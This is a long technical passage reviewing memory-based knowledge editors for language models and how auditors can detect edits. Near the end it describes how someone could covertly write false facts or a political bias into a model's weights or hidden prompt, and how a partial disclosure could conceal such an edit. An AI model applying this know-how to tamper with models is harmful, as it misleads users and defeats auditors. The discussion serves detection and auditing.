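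SERAC can also fail when edits agree with each other, because it passes only one to the counterfactual model and some questions need several. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of one edit that puts a company's total assets at 2 million and another that puts its total liabilities at 1 million. The company's debt ratio is then 0.5, but working it out requires both edits. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that the joint scope of several edits is larger than the union of their separate scopes. Mitchell and colleagues define the joint scope as that union.

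The cache may also grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator could periodically train a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then empty the cache. This would make auditing harder, because the corrections would then be in the new model's weights and no longer stored as readable text.

### When the base model has to follow the prompt

The simplest in-context editor adds a sentence such as "The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz" to the start of the prompt. Most methods of this type need no training, as *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) points out, and they work on commercial models that outsiders can access only through an interface. SERAC passes the query to a second, smaller model trained to follow edits. In-context editing leaves the query with the base model, whose weights still favour "Scholz" even though the prompt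 now says "Merz".

In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues measured how much this difference mattered. They kept SERAC's cache and classifier but sent the selected edit and the query to the base model, T5-large. The share of in-scope questions answered correctly fell from 98.6% to 48.7%, and from 91.3% to 27.8% on a harder set. The classifier was unchanged, so the loss came from the base model, which often answered from its weights even though the correction was in its prompt.

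Models have become better at this since then. Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, makes it much more likely to follow the prompt over what it learned in training. FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model, answered 98.4% of in-scope questions correctly when its prompt contained retrieved edits. But it also tended to follow edits that were irrelevant to the question. Only 24.5% of its answers to out-of-scope questions stayed the same, although the test was deliberately hard, with many questions about the same subject as an edit.

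IKE, an in-context editor from 2023, tries to prevent both errors with examples in the prompt. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, describe three kinds. For the chancellor edit they could look like this:

- A copy demonstration states the new fact directly: "The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz."
- An update demonstration puts it in different words: "Germany's head of government is now Friedrich Merz."
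- A retain demonstration states a related fact that should not change: "The capital of Germany is Berlin."

Copy demonstrations are for reliability, update demonstrations for generalization and retain demonstrations for locality. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that IKE selects them by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two text vectors. IKE doesn't decide whether the edit applies. Chen and colleagues object that IKE handles a single fact and assumes it is relevant, whereas a deployed system has many edits and receives many queries that concern none of them.

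Nafee and colleagues warn that too many unhelpful retain demonstrations can push the model back to its old answer. If there are too few retain demonstrations, the new answer spreads to neighbouring facts.

### Asking the base model whether an edit is relevant

Chen and colleagues' own method, EREN, adds the missing router by using the base model as one. EREN stores its edits as short declarative sentences in a "notebook". For each query, a retriever (a network that finds texts similar to a query) selects the five closest notes. The system then prompts the base model to answer from these notes or reply that the question is unanswerable. If the model replies "unanswerable", the system prompts it again without the notes, and it answers from its weights. Otherwise, the system keeps the answer based on the notes.

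EREN can combine edits, as the debt-ratio question requires, because several notes can appear in the same prompt. With the same FLAN-T5-XL model and questions, the separate relevance check also raised locality, the share of out-of-scope answers that stayed unchanged, from 24.5% to 96.8%, while accuracy on in-scope questions fell only from 98.4% to 96.9%.

Those results depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. When Tang and colleagues ran EREN with its default prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the new answer to only 22% of the edit prompts in a set of recent Chinese economic statistics. Its answers to neighbouring questions mostly stayed the same, which would be consistent with the model ignoring relevant notes as well as irrelevant ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the prompt needs adjusting for each model. An operator who replaces the base model could therefore disable many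 edits without changing the notebook, so an auditor needs to know the prompt template and the model version as well as the stored text.

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, propose a similar method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with three steps:

1. Semantic filtering: a retriever finds the stored statements most similar to the query.
2. Knowledge confirmation: the base model picks the statement that best matches what the question asks, or replies "no relevant fact".
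3. Contextual reasoning: the base model answers with the chosen statement in its prompt. If it found none relevant, it receives the question alone.

The second step is necessary because similarity doesn't reliably show whether an edit applies to a question. He and colleagues compared different kinds of test question with the stored statements and found that questions about another attribute of the same subject were very similar to them. "What is the capital of Germany?" may therefore retrieve the statement about the chancellor, which the base model must then reject. EREN makes the same kind of check but passes on all the retrieved notes, while SCR keeps only the best one. SCR therefore has difficulty, as SERAC does, with questions that need two edits.

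SCR's confirmation prompt instructs the model to reject the statements if they cannot answer the question. The chancellor line alone doesn't name a party, so a model that followed this instruction literally would discard the line when asked about the party and answer "SPD" from memory, which would make the query a bypass. He and colleagues don't test this explanation, but SCR did worst on the consequences of edits with all three models they tried. On direct questions about WikiData counterfactual edits, SCR with Llama-3.1-8B scored 92%, compared with 24% for EREN in Tang and colleagues' tests. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the details of the relevance prompt matter a great deal.

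### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built a method for questions such as the one about the chancellor's party. Their test set contains more than 9,000 questions that each depend on a chain of two to four facts, at least one of which an edit has changed. The method, MeLLo, has the base model split the question into subquestions and answer each from memory first. A retriever then finds the stored edit closest to the subquestion, and the base model checks whether the edit contradicts its tentative answer. If it does, the edit replaces the answer. For "Which party does the chancellor of Germany belong to?", the steps would be:

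| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Closest stored edit | Contradiction? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Olaf Scholz | The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz | yes | Friedrich Merz |
| Which party does Friedrich Merz belong to? | CDU | The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz | no | CDU |

MeLLo has no similarity threshold. It retrieves an edit for every subquestion, however remote, so the contradiction check determines whether the edit is used. This can work, as in the second row, where the retrieved edit has nothing to do with Merz's party and the base model keeps its own answer. That answer comes from the base model's general knowledge, which SERAC does not use once it has selected an edit. The written steps also give an auditor a record of where the model used an edit.

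In 2023, MeLLo did much better on these questions than weight editors. With the edits for one question applied at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9% correctly using MeLLo and 11.8% using MEMIT. Zhong and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got any of three phrasings right. With the edits for 3,000 questions applied at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2% and MEMIT's to 5.4%. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell from 52.1% to 30.9% with MeLLo. On a second set of questions, which used real changes such as new heads of government, GPT-3.5 with MeLLo scored 91.1% with one question's edits and 85.5% with the edits for all 1,868 questions. MeLLo's retriever has to find every relevant edit in a chain, which becomes harder as the memory grows.

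Splitting a question into subquestions can cause the system to miss a relevant edit. If the base model's first subquestion is "Which party leads the German government?", it may answer "SPD", and the chancellor line may not seem to contradict that. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) addresses this problem. Its memory stores each edit with the simple question it answers, which is closer in form to a subquestion and so easier to match.

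### Learning what to put in the prompt

The retrievers described so far rank texts by similarity. Nafee and colleagues instead trained one to choose the retain demonstrations that help. Their system, DR-IKE, adds demonstrations one at a time, and each time the retriever receives a reward of +1 if the base model gives the new answer and −1 if it doesn't. A learned threshold determines how many to include. On Llama-3.1-8B, edit success rose from 76% with IKE to 89% with DR-IKE, but the share of neighbouring facts left unchanged fell from 76% to 66%.

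The reward explains the loss. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from an overlapping research group, point out that DR-IKE gains nothing by protecting neighbouring facts. Its retriever therefore learned to discard the retain demonstrations, whose purpose is to do just that. Their own system, MO-IKE, chooses and orders all three kinds of demonstration and decides when to stop. In simplified notation, its reward is

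$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{edit prompt right}] - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{1}[\text{paraphrase wrong}] - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{neighbouring fact wrong}]$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed penalties. Their results on CounterFact with Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Method | Edit success | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE | 92.0% | 57.7% |

The gain in neighbouring facts is 23 points over DR-IKE but less than 6 over plain IKE, because most of the 23 points restore what DR-IKE had lost. Even the best method changes about four in ten neighbouring facts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limits of in-context learning itself. The retriever trained with Llama-3.2 transferred to Mistral-7B, where it worked about as well as one trained on Mistral itself.

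Tang and colleagues' system, KEDAS, combines the two designs. A trained filter decides which stored edits are relevant to a query, and unrelated queries go to the unmodified base model, as in SERAC. For a related query, KEDAS puts up to three edits into the prompt and turns on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the same base model follow edits in general. Any particular fact about Germany is stored in the text memory, not in the adapter. The memory holds each edit in three forms: as a question and answer, as a statement, and as a statement with alternative names. A language model writes the additional versions, so an auditor has to check them too.

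Most of KEDAS's locality comes from its routing. When Tang and colleagues removed the filter on the Chinese statistics, edit success remained at 99.8%, but the share of unrelated comprehension questions whose answers stayed the same fell from 100% to 11.4%. They had trained the filter on data from the same collection, so the perfect score may not hold elsewhere. On company finances, only 62.5% of answers to one set of neighbouring questions stayed the same even with the filter. Tang and colleagues suspect that the filter generalizes poorly in some cases.

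## How do editors that attach vectors or extra parameters work?

Text-memory editors need a model that can use a correction stored as text. Adaptor editors directly change the output of one or more layers, using numbers that an optimizer has already tuned to produce the new answer, as with ROME's value vector v*.

GRACE keeps these numbers in separate entries. WISE trains one large matrix to hold many edits, which makes the edits much harder to tell apart. Later designs mix the two approaches in different proportions.

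### GRACE: vectors with a radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced GRACE in *Aging with GRACE*. It attaches a list of entries, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry has three parts:

- The key, k_i, is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the edit prompt. In a left-to-right model, GRACE takes it from the last token of the prompt.
- The value, v_i, is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent on the error in the new answer.
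- The radius, ε_i, is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

GRACE takes its key from the end of the prompt, so the key also reflects the relation, unlike ROME's key for Germany. In principle, GRACE can therefore keep separate entries for Germany's chancellor and its capital.

When a query arrives, GRACE compares the vector *h* that enters the layer with every key and finds the nearest one, k_i*. With *d* for Euclidean distance and L(h) for the layer's normal output, the new output is

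$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } d(h, k_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ L(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i\, d(h, k_i)$$

This distance test is GRACE's router. If the query falls outside the radius, the layer works as usual and the base model's answer doesn't change. In the 60-million-parameter T5 model that Hartvigsen and colleagues edited, each entry had only 1,537 numbers: 1,024 for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius.

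### Add, expand and split

GRACE does not always create a new entry for a new edit. It first measures the distance *d* from the edit's vector to the nearest existing key, then does one of three things. Every new entry starts with radius ε₀.

- Add: if the codebook is empty or *d* is greater than ε_i + ε₀, GRACE creates an entry with radius ε₀.
- Expand: if the edit is closer than that and has the same answer as the nearest entry, GRACE creates nothing and increases that entry's radius by ε₀.
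- Split: if the edit is that close but has a different answer, GRACE creates an entry and sets both radii to *d*/2, so that the two regions only just touch.

Three edits about German politics show how these operations interact. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses invented vector positions on a line and sets ε₀ to 1.

| Edit | Position | Operation | Codebook afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
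| The chancellor of Germany is → Friedrich Merz | 0 | add | Merz: centre 0, radius 1 |
| Who is Germany's chancellor? → Friedrich Merz | −1.5 | expand | Merz: centre 0, radius 2 |
| The president of Germany is → Frank-Walter Steinmeier | 1.2 | split | Merz: centre 0, radius 0.6; Steinmeier: centre 1.2, radius 0.6 |

The operator needed the second edit because the rephrased question fell outside the first radius, and the third because the expanded entry also covered the question about the president, which then received "Merz". Splitting the entry corrects the answer about the president but shrinks the chancellor entry's radius to 0.6. The second edit, at −1.5, is now outside that radius, so "Who is Germany's chancellor?" gets "Olaf Scholz" again. The codebook has no record of the second edit, although nobody withdrew it.

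Hartvigsen and colleagues don't report how often edits disappear in this way. After 1,000 zsRE edits, their T5 model still had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 0.96 on the edited questions, so such losses must have been rare there. They could have been more common on a task of sorting Supreme Court documents by topic, where final accuracy on the edited documents was 0.82.

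Expansion also means that the number of entries no longer matches the number of edits. The 1,000 zsRE edits occupied only 137 keys, or about 7.3 edits per key. Much of this sharing is harmless, because the edits consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each, and it makes sense for wordings of the same question to share an entry. But there were fewer keys than questions, so some entries must have served more than one question. That can happen whenever two nearby questions have the same answer. For example, Friedrich Merz is both chancellor and leader of the CDU, so a correction about the CDU's leader could be merged into the chancellor's entry. Deleting that entry would then remove both corrections.

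Edits share keys more often when they have the same answer. When Hartvigsen and colleagues replaced false sentences in biographies with correct ones, nearly every answer was unique, so 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys.

### The radius is hard to set

A large starting radius makes each edit reach more rephrasings but also more unrelated queries. In the T5 experiments, this compromise worked reasonably well at some middle layers, but it has mostly failed on larger left-to-right models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied GRACE to LLaMA-2-7B with starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and few rephrasings received the new answer at any of these settings. Repeated splits had made the radii so small that the entries covered little besides their own edit prompts. They also suspect that the last token's vector in a left-to-right model represents a sentence's meaning poorly.

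Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, found a related problem in models that answer questions about medical images. GRACE and a similar editor, BalancEdit, were highly sensitive to the radius setting, and the best values differed by orders of magnitude between models. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states, which lie in a narrow cone whose width varies from model to model. A radius of 3 could cover almost nothing in one model and many unrelated queries in another, so an auditor can't judge an entry's scope from the radius alone.

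### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

WISE uses far more parameters to hold edits than GRACE does. It copies the second feed-forward matrix, W_proj, of one mid-to-late layer and trains only the copy. Wang and colleagues call the original the main memory and the copy the side memory. In LLaMA-2-7B, they chose layer 27 of 32, counting from 0, where the matrix contains about 45 million numbers. A single GRACE entry at the same layer and matrix would contain about 15,000.

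WISE's side memory starts as a copy of the original, so it retains what the original contributes to unrelated answers. WISE may therefore still answer correctly when it sends a query there by mistake, whereas SERAC rarely does when it wrongly sends a query to its counterfactual model.

To choose between the two matrices, WISE computes an activation score. Let W be the original matrix, W' the copy, and k(x) the vector that enters the matrix for a query *x*. The score is

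$$s(x) = \big\|(W' - W)\,k(x)\big\|_2$$

This is the size of the change in the layer's output if the copy took over from the original. Before the first edit, it is zero for every query. Training on a new answer raises it for the edit prompt, but tends to raise it for other queries too, so WISE adds a second loss to keep them apart. With x_e for an edit prompt and x_i for an unrelated one, the loss is

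$$L_a = \max\big(0,\, s(x_i) - \alpha\big) + \max\big(0,\, \beta - s(x_e)\big) + \max\big(0,\, \gamma - (s(x_e) - s(x_i))\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set α to 5, β to 20 and γ to 10. The first term penalizes unrelated prompts that score above 5, the second penalizes edit prompts that score below 20, and the third penalizes a gap of less than 10 between them. Once the first two terms reach zero, the gap is at least 15, so the third affects training only while at least one of the first two is above zero.

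The loss improves locality but makes the edits less reliable. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, locality was 100% with the loss and 72% without it, while reliability was 77% with it and 84% without it. The unrelated questions used to measure locality came from a different dataset, which makes them easy to recognize as out of scope.

### One threshold for every edit

WISE still has to decide how high a score must be before the side memory takes over. It uses the lowest score that any edit prompt has reached:

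$$\epsilon = \min_{x_e} s(x_e)$$

Queries that score above ε go to the side memory, and the rest go to the original matrix. The edit with the lowest score sets this threshold for all edits.

Suppose that the chancellor edit scores 26 and a second edit scores 22, so ε is 22. The question "Who is the chancellor of Austria?" scores 14 and goes to the original matrix. The operator then corrects the publication language of a magazine, and after training that edit scores only 11, which lowers ε to 11. Even if the Austrian question still scores 14, the side memory now handles it, although the new edit was unrelated to Austria or chancellors. The answer may well stay the same, but this is no longer guaranteed.

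In the published algorithm, the threshold ε is a running minimum, so it never rises. WISE records each edit's score at the time of the edit but continues to train the side memory afterwards. An early edit's score could later drift below the threshold, and its prompt would then get the base model's answer again.

If a query scores 17, an auditor can tell that the side memory answered it, but not which edit was responsible. W' − W combines the changes from all the edits, as a weight editor's update does.

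### Random masks and merging

Thousands of edits to one matrix would overwrite each other, as they do in the base weights. WISE reduces this by dividing the edits into groups called shards. Each shard has its own copy of the side memory and a random mask that selects a fixed share of the matrix entries. Training on that shard can change only the selected entries. The standard setting is two shards with masks that each select 20% of the entries, so the two masks overlap on about 4% of the matrix (0.2 × 0.2).

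When the shards are full, WISE merges them into one matrix with a method called TIES. It works in three steps:

1. Trim: discard the smallest changes in each copy.
2. Elect a sign: for each matrix entry, decide whether the combined change should be positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign.

If one shard changed an entry by +0.4 and the other changed the same entry by −0.1, a plain average would give +0.15 and weaken the first shard's edits. TIES chooses the positive sign, so it keeps the +0.4 and discards the −0.1. In a test with 100 edits, reliability was 85% with TIES and 63% with a plain average.

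Overlapping masks performed better than separate ones, with reliability of 73% against 64% for five shards of 20% each and 1,000 edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared entries act as anchors that help the copies fit together. Separate masks would have been better for an auditor, however, who could assign every changed entry to one shard if the operator had saved the masks.

The complete system has two versions. WISE-Merge keeps merging new shards into a single side memory. WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories and, for each query, uses the one with the highest activation score. With WISE-Retrieve, an auditor can at least find out which group of edits supplied an answer. But after 3,000 zsRE edits, it picked the right side memory only about 60% of the time. Replaying some earlier edits during training, so that each new side memory learned to ignore them, raised this to nearly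 88%.

At 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve averaged 0.73 over reliability, generalization and locality, hardly better than WISE-Merge's 0.71. It would have averaged 0.82 if its router had always selected the right memory. The side memories hold most of the edits well enough, so much of the loss comes from the router.

### MEMOIR: a mask for each edit

A different team, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, kept the idea of one extra matrix but gave the router a record of every edit. The extra matrix, W_m, starts at zero, and its output is added to that of the original matrix, W₀. A mask M decides which columns of W_m take part:

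$$\text{output} = W_0\,a + W_m\,(M \odot a)$$

Here *a* is the vector that enters the layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a 0 in the mask switches off the corresponding column. In LLaMA-3-8B, the layer has 14,336 columns, and each mask keeps 4,096 of them.

WISE draws its masks at random for groups of edits, whereas MEMOIR computes a mask from each prompt. MEMOIR averages the layer's input over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and marks the 4,096 largest entries. A fixed shuffle then assigns those positions to other columns, so that edits don't all change the few columns that are most active for every prompt. Two wordings of the same question produce similar inputs and therefore similar masks.

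MEMOIR saves the mask of each edit. For a new query, it computes a mask in the same way and finds the saved mask with the greatest overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold, the layer uses the saved mask instead of the query's own, so a rephrased question activates exactly the columns that the original edit changed. Otherwise, W_m stays off and the base model answers. When Wang and colleagues removed this matching step, generalization fell from 85% to 77% and locality from 100% to 68%.

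MEMOIR's router, unlike WISE's, picks out one edit. A log of saved masks would show which edit each query matched, and a new edit doesn't lower the threshold for the others. However, each edit uses 4,096 columns, so no more than three edits could have entirely separate columns, and two masks drawn at random would have about 1,170 in common. Later edits therefore keep changing columns that earlier ones rely on, so although a mask identifies where an edit was written, the values there now may come partly from other edits.

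This sharing did modest damage in MEMOIR's tests. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR scored 94% on reliability, 85% on generalization and 100% on locality, while WISE scored 66%, 64% and 100%. MEMOIR's accuracy on the first 100 edits was still about 90% at the end. After 15,000 edits, its scores were 87%, 78% and 98%.

Another team got much lower figures for MEMOIR on the same model and dataset. In their own comparison, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (*LadderEdit*, 2026) report 77%, 71% and 80% after 1,000 edits. They don't explain the difference.

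### A separate adapter for every edit

Several recent editors give each edit its own LoRA adapter, so that edits share no parameters and don't overwrite each other. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. The rank *r*, the number of columns in B, sets the size of the adapter.

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of this approach. Its system, SoLA, trains an adapter for each edit, saves the last token's hidden state as the adapter's key, and then freezes both. A query activates the adapter with the nearest key if it lies within a fixed distance of that key. Deleting the key reverses the edit. If the model has adapters in several layers, the choice made at the first of those layers applies to all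 of them.

SoLA freezes its keys in response to a problem with MELO, an earlier editor that groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more often MELO moved its centres, the more often a query activated an adapter other than the one that had learned its edit. In SoLA, a later edit can't move or retrain an earlier one, but a query meant for the earlier edit can still activate the later one if the later one is closer to the query.

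SoLA's reported accuracy is only slightly higher than MELO's, at 0.86 compared with 0.85 when averaged over edited and unedited zsRE questions. These averages are the safest figures to use because the GRACE results in the comparison match those Hartvigsen and colleagues published, except that the headings for edited and unedited questions are swapped. The main comparison also does not report results for rephrased prompts, where a fixed distance is most likely to fail.

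Separate adapters take up a lot of space, and LadderEdit is an attempt to shrink them without merging them. Yu and colleagues first train a full adapter for the edit, in practice one of rank 8, and then look for the smallest version that still works. A standard decomposition splits the adapter into directions ordered by size, and a rank-*r* version keeps only the *r* largest. To guess how many it needs, LadderEdit computes

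$$S(r) = \frac{T(r)}{\max(\mu, 0) + \epsilon}$$

T(r) is the share of the adapter that a rank-*r* version leaves out. The margin μ measures by how much the full adapter passes its tests for reliability, generalization and locality. An adapter with a larger margin can lose more before it fails them. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. LadderEdit uses the lowest rank for which S(r) is below a fixed cutoff.

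This is only a guess, so LadderEdit checks the compressed adapter on the edit prompt, some rephrasings and some unrelated prompts. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit tries the next rank up and continues until one passes or it gets back to the full adapter. It stores the full adapter even if that fails too, so an entry's presence doesn't prove that the edit works, and an auditor would also want the result of the check.

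In a stream of 2,000 edits, rank 1 was enough for 81% of zsRE edits and 76% of CounterFact edits. LadderEdit used about a fifth of the storage of full adapters. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, it matched the full adapters, with 95% reliability, 91% generalization and 100% locality. After 50,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to facts, to Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 75%, 84% and 98% on the same measures. The prompts used for scoring were separate from those used for the check.

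These figures overstate the complete system's performance, because the main tests leave out the router. Yu and colleagues give LadderEdit the correct adapter for each test prompt. When a trained retriever had to find the adapter among the 1,000, reliability fell from 95% to 90% and generalization from 91% to 86%. With an off-the-shelf retriever, they fell to 85% and 81%. Full adapters lost about as much, so compression didn't cause the drop.

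The 50,000-edit comparison with older editors is less useful because its scores for GRACE and WISE match, to two decimal places, the MEMOIR paper's scores for a different model (LLaMA-3-8B), dataset (zsRE) and number of edits (15,000). The scores for 10,000 edits likewise match the MEMOIR paper's scores for 7,000. LadderEdit's own results don't depend on these scores, but its lead over GRACE and WISE at this scale is not well established.

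Yu and colleagues acknowledge that compression makes an entry harder to inspect, because a compressed adapter can pass the same tests as the full one while changing the layer in different directions. They recommend logging the checks and repeating them periodically.

### Text records with two shared adapters

*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) combines adapters with a text memory. Its system, RRDA, stores each edit as a line of text, and a router decides whether to put one of those lines into the prompt. All the edits share two LoRA adapters. The edit adapter is active when the prompt contains a stored line, and it makes the model favour the new answer over the old one. The locality adapter is active for all other queries and makes the model favour the original answer.

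KEDAS also pairs text records with a shared adapter, but it sends unrelated queries to the unmodified base model. RRDA passes those queries through its locality adapter. This may protect their answers better in practice, but RRDA's design doesn't guarantee that they will match the base model's answers, whereas GRACE's distance test does.

Zhang and Huang measured how much the text and the adapters each contribute. Like Meng and colleagues on CounterFact, they counted an answer as correct if it was more probable than its rival. With Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of correct answers over edit prompts, rephrasings and neighbouring questions together were:

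| Setting | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 41.4% | 43.8% | 29.3% |
| Adapters without text | 42.8% | 49.0% | 52.8% |
| Text without adapters | 78.6% | 84.1% | 92.3% |
| Text and adapters | 81.8% | 89.5% | 99.2% |

Most of the change in the model's answers comes from the text. On zsRE, the adapters mainly help with neighbouring questions, where accuracy rose from 76% with text alone to 88%. On MQuAKE-CF, for which Zhang and Huang wrote their own unrelated questions, the adapters had a large effect even without any text. An auditor who read only the text records would therefore miss some of what changes the model's answers.

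The best router depended on the kind of question. On CounterFact, a router that compared the meanings of sentences correctly applied no edit to only 49% of the neighbouring questions, while a small network trained on word overlap did so for 98.5%. On zsRE, a router that matched the subject's name got every neighbouring question wrong, because those questions are about the same subjects as the edits. Comparing meanings got 90% right.

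### Which designs keep an entry for each edit?

The table ranks the designs by how much of an edit remains separate from the others, starting with the most.

| Design | What belongs to one edit alone | What several edits share |
|---|---|---|
| SoLA and LadderEdit | an adapter and the means of looking it up | no edited parameters |
| RRDA (dual adapters) | a line of readable text | both adapters |
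| GRACE | an entry, unless the edit was absorbed into another | entries with the same answer |
| MEMOIR | a saved mask | many of the columns that the mask selects |
| WISE-Retrieve | nothing | a side memory for each group of edits, and the threshold |
| WISE-Merge | nothing | one side memory and the threshold |

The order of GRACE and MEMOIR is debatable. MEMOIR has a record for every edit and GRACE doesn't, but the record only shows where the edit is stored. A GRACE entry contains everything that produces the new answer, so an auditor can test it in isolation, even if it serves several edits. RRDA would come first if readability were the criterion, since an adapter in SoLA or LadderEdit is as opaque as a GRACE vector. RRDA comes second here because its text takes effect through adapters shared by all the edits, and retraining those adapters could change how every stored line works.

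## Can an auditor find out which edits a model carries?

Most editors change the weights directly, which makes it hard to trace which edits a model has received and what they do. Hartvigsen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a transparent editor such as GRACE. Its codebook is separate from the weights, so an auditor can detach it, see which answer each value produces and examine the region that each radius covers.

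### What inspecting a codebook involves

Hartvigsen and colleagues demonstrated this on their T5 model. They made 1,000 edits in sequence, and after each one they ran a separate set of rephrased questions through the model and recorded which entry, if any, each question activated. When a question activated an entry, the answer was usually right. With large starting radii, entries covered too many questions. With the smallest radius, 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries and still missed about 40% of the rephrasings. Some entries covered a steady number of questions throughout, while the number for others varied widely.

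A codebook therefore lets an auditor trace an answer to one entry, which a weight editor does not allow. But the researchers already had the questions, and an auditor who has only the codebook cannot read them from its keys. The key for the chancellor edit, for example, is a vector, and nobody can read "The chancellor of Germany is" from it. The auditor must guess a question and check whether its vector falls within a key's radius.

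The new answer is easier to recover, because the auditor can run the model with the stored value and read the output. The entry may also contain the answer itself. The paper's text lists the answer as part of each entry, but its pseudocode stores only the key, the value and the radius.

Keeping the original questions beside the vectors helps an auditor spot mistaken edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues print a few sample entries with their questions, and one entry gives the answer "George McRae" to five questions about the Queen Victoria Building. Four ask who designed it, but the fifth asks whom it was designed for, so the architect's name is probably the wrong answer to that one. A reader can see this immediately from the questions, but not from the key, value and radius.

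An auditor can read the edits in a text memory directly, because its entries are the questions and answers themselves. A merged WISE memory has no entries, because all the edits share one matrix. The operator could keep a separate log, but WISE doesn't use the log to answer, so the log might not match the edits in the matrix. An auditor who knows only that a system uses a "memory-based editor" can't tell whether it has readable entries.

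### Why a readable list may be incomplete

An auditor who reads a SERAC cache learns which edits it holds, but the system's answers also depend on the base weights, any instructions the operator adds to the prompt, and other trained parts such as SERAC's counterfactual model. Even if every entry in the cache is a legitimate correction, somebody could have used ROME to write a false fact into the base model before adding the cache.

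An auditor with a trusted reference can use a cryptographic hash to rule out changes to the base weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. If the operator claims to run an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, the auditor can compare the hash of the operator's weights with the hash of the developer's release. A match shows that nobody has edited that file since the release. The auditor still has to confirm that the running system loads the same file, and the comparison can't detect an edit that the developer made before release. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because converting the weights to a more compact number format also changes the hash.

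An auditor may have no reference to check a fine-tuned model against. In *Position*, Youssef and colleagues imagine somebody who publishes a news-summarizing model and says it is an existing model fine-tuned on a large news dataset. The model may be better at summaries and also contain an edit that favours a political view. Its hash would differ from the original model's with or without the edit, so the auditor would need evidence that the claimed training, and nothing else, produced these weights. Youssef and colleagues want platforms or third parties to verify this. They also propose a voluntary badge for publishers who disclose which facts they edited and with which method. A badge could encourage honest publishers to keep records, but an attacker could get one by disclosing only the harmless edits.

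An auditor needs to check the prompt separately, because hashing the weights cannot detect edits made there. Operators often add instructions that users never see, and if those instructions include a sentence about the chancellor, it works as an in-context edit.

### Testing one fact at a time

Without a trusted copy, an auditor must look for traces of editing in the model itself. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of "detecting knowledge edits", or DEED. The auditor asks the model about a fact, and a classifier decides whether the answer comes from the original training or from a later edit. The auditor doesn't need the exact edit prompt. The classifier uses the last layer's hidden state at the final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. These are useful because editing tends to make a model unusually confident of the new answer.

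The experiments covered four weight editors, including MALMEN, a relative of MEND that makes many edits at once. The models were GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old in 2024. Each classifier trained on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged). On an unedited model, the score was close to 50%.

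| Editor | Best F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% |

MEND's edits are harder to detect partly because MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts. Hidden states didn't always help detect edits. In MEND's worst case, a classifier that used only the probabilities scored 73.0%.

Precision would be much lower in a real search, where few facts are edited. The test sets seem to have contained about as many edited facts as unedited ones, since the precision on the unedited model was close to 50%. On such a balanced test, the best ROME classifier's precision of 98.6% and recall of 97.4% mean that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. An auditor might check 10,000 facts of which ten are edited. The ROME classifier would then find nearly all ten edits but also wrongly flag about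 140 unedited facts. The best MEMIT classifier would find about nine edits and wrongly flag more than 1,200 unedited facts. DEED is therefore better suited to checking a short list of suspicious facts than to searching a whole model.

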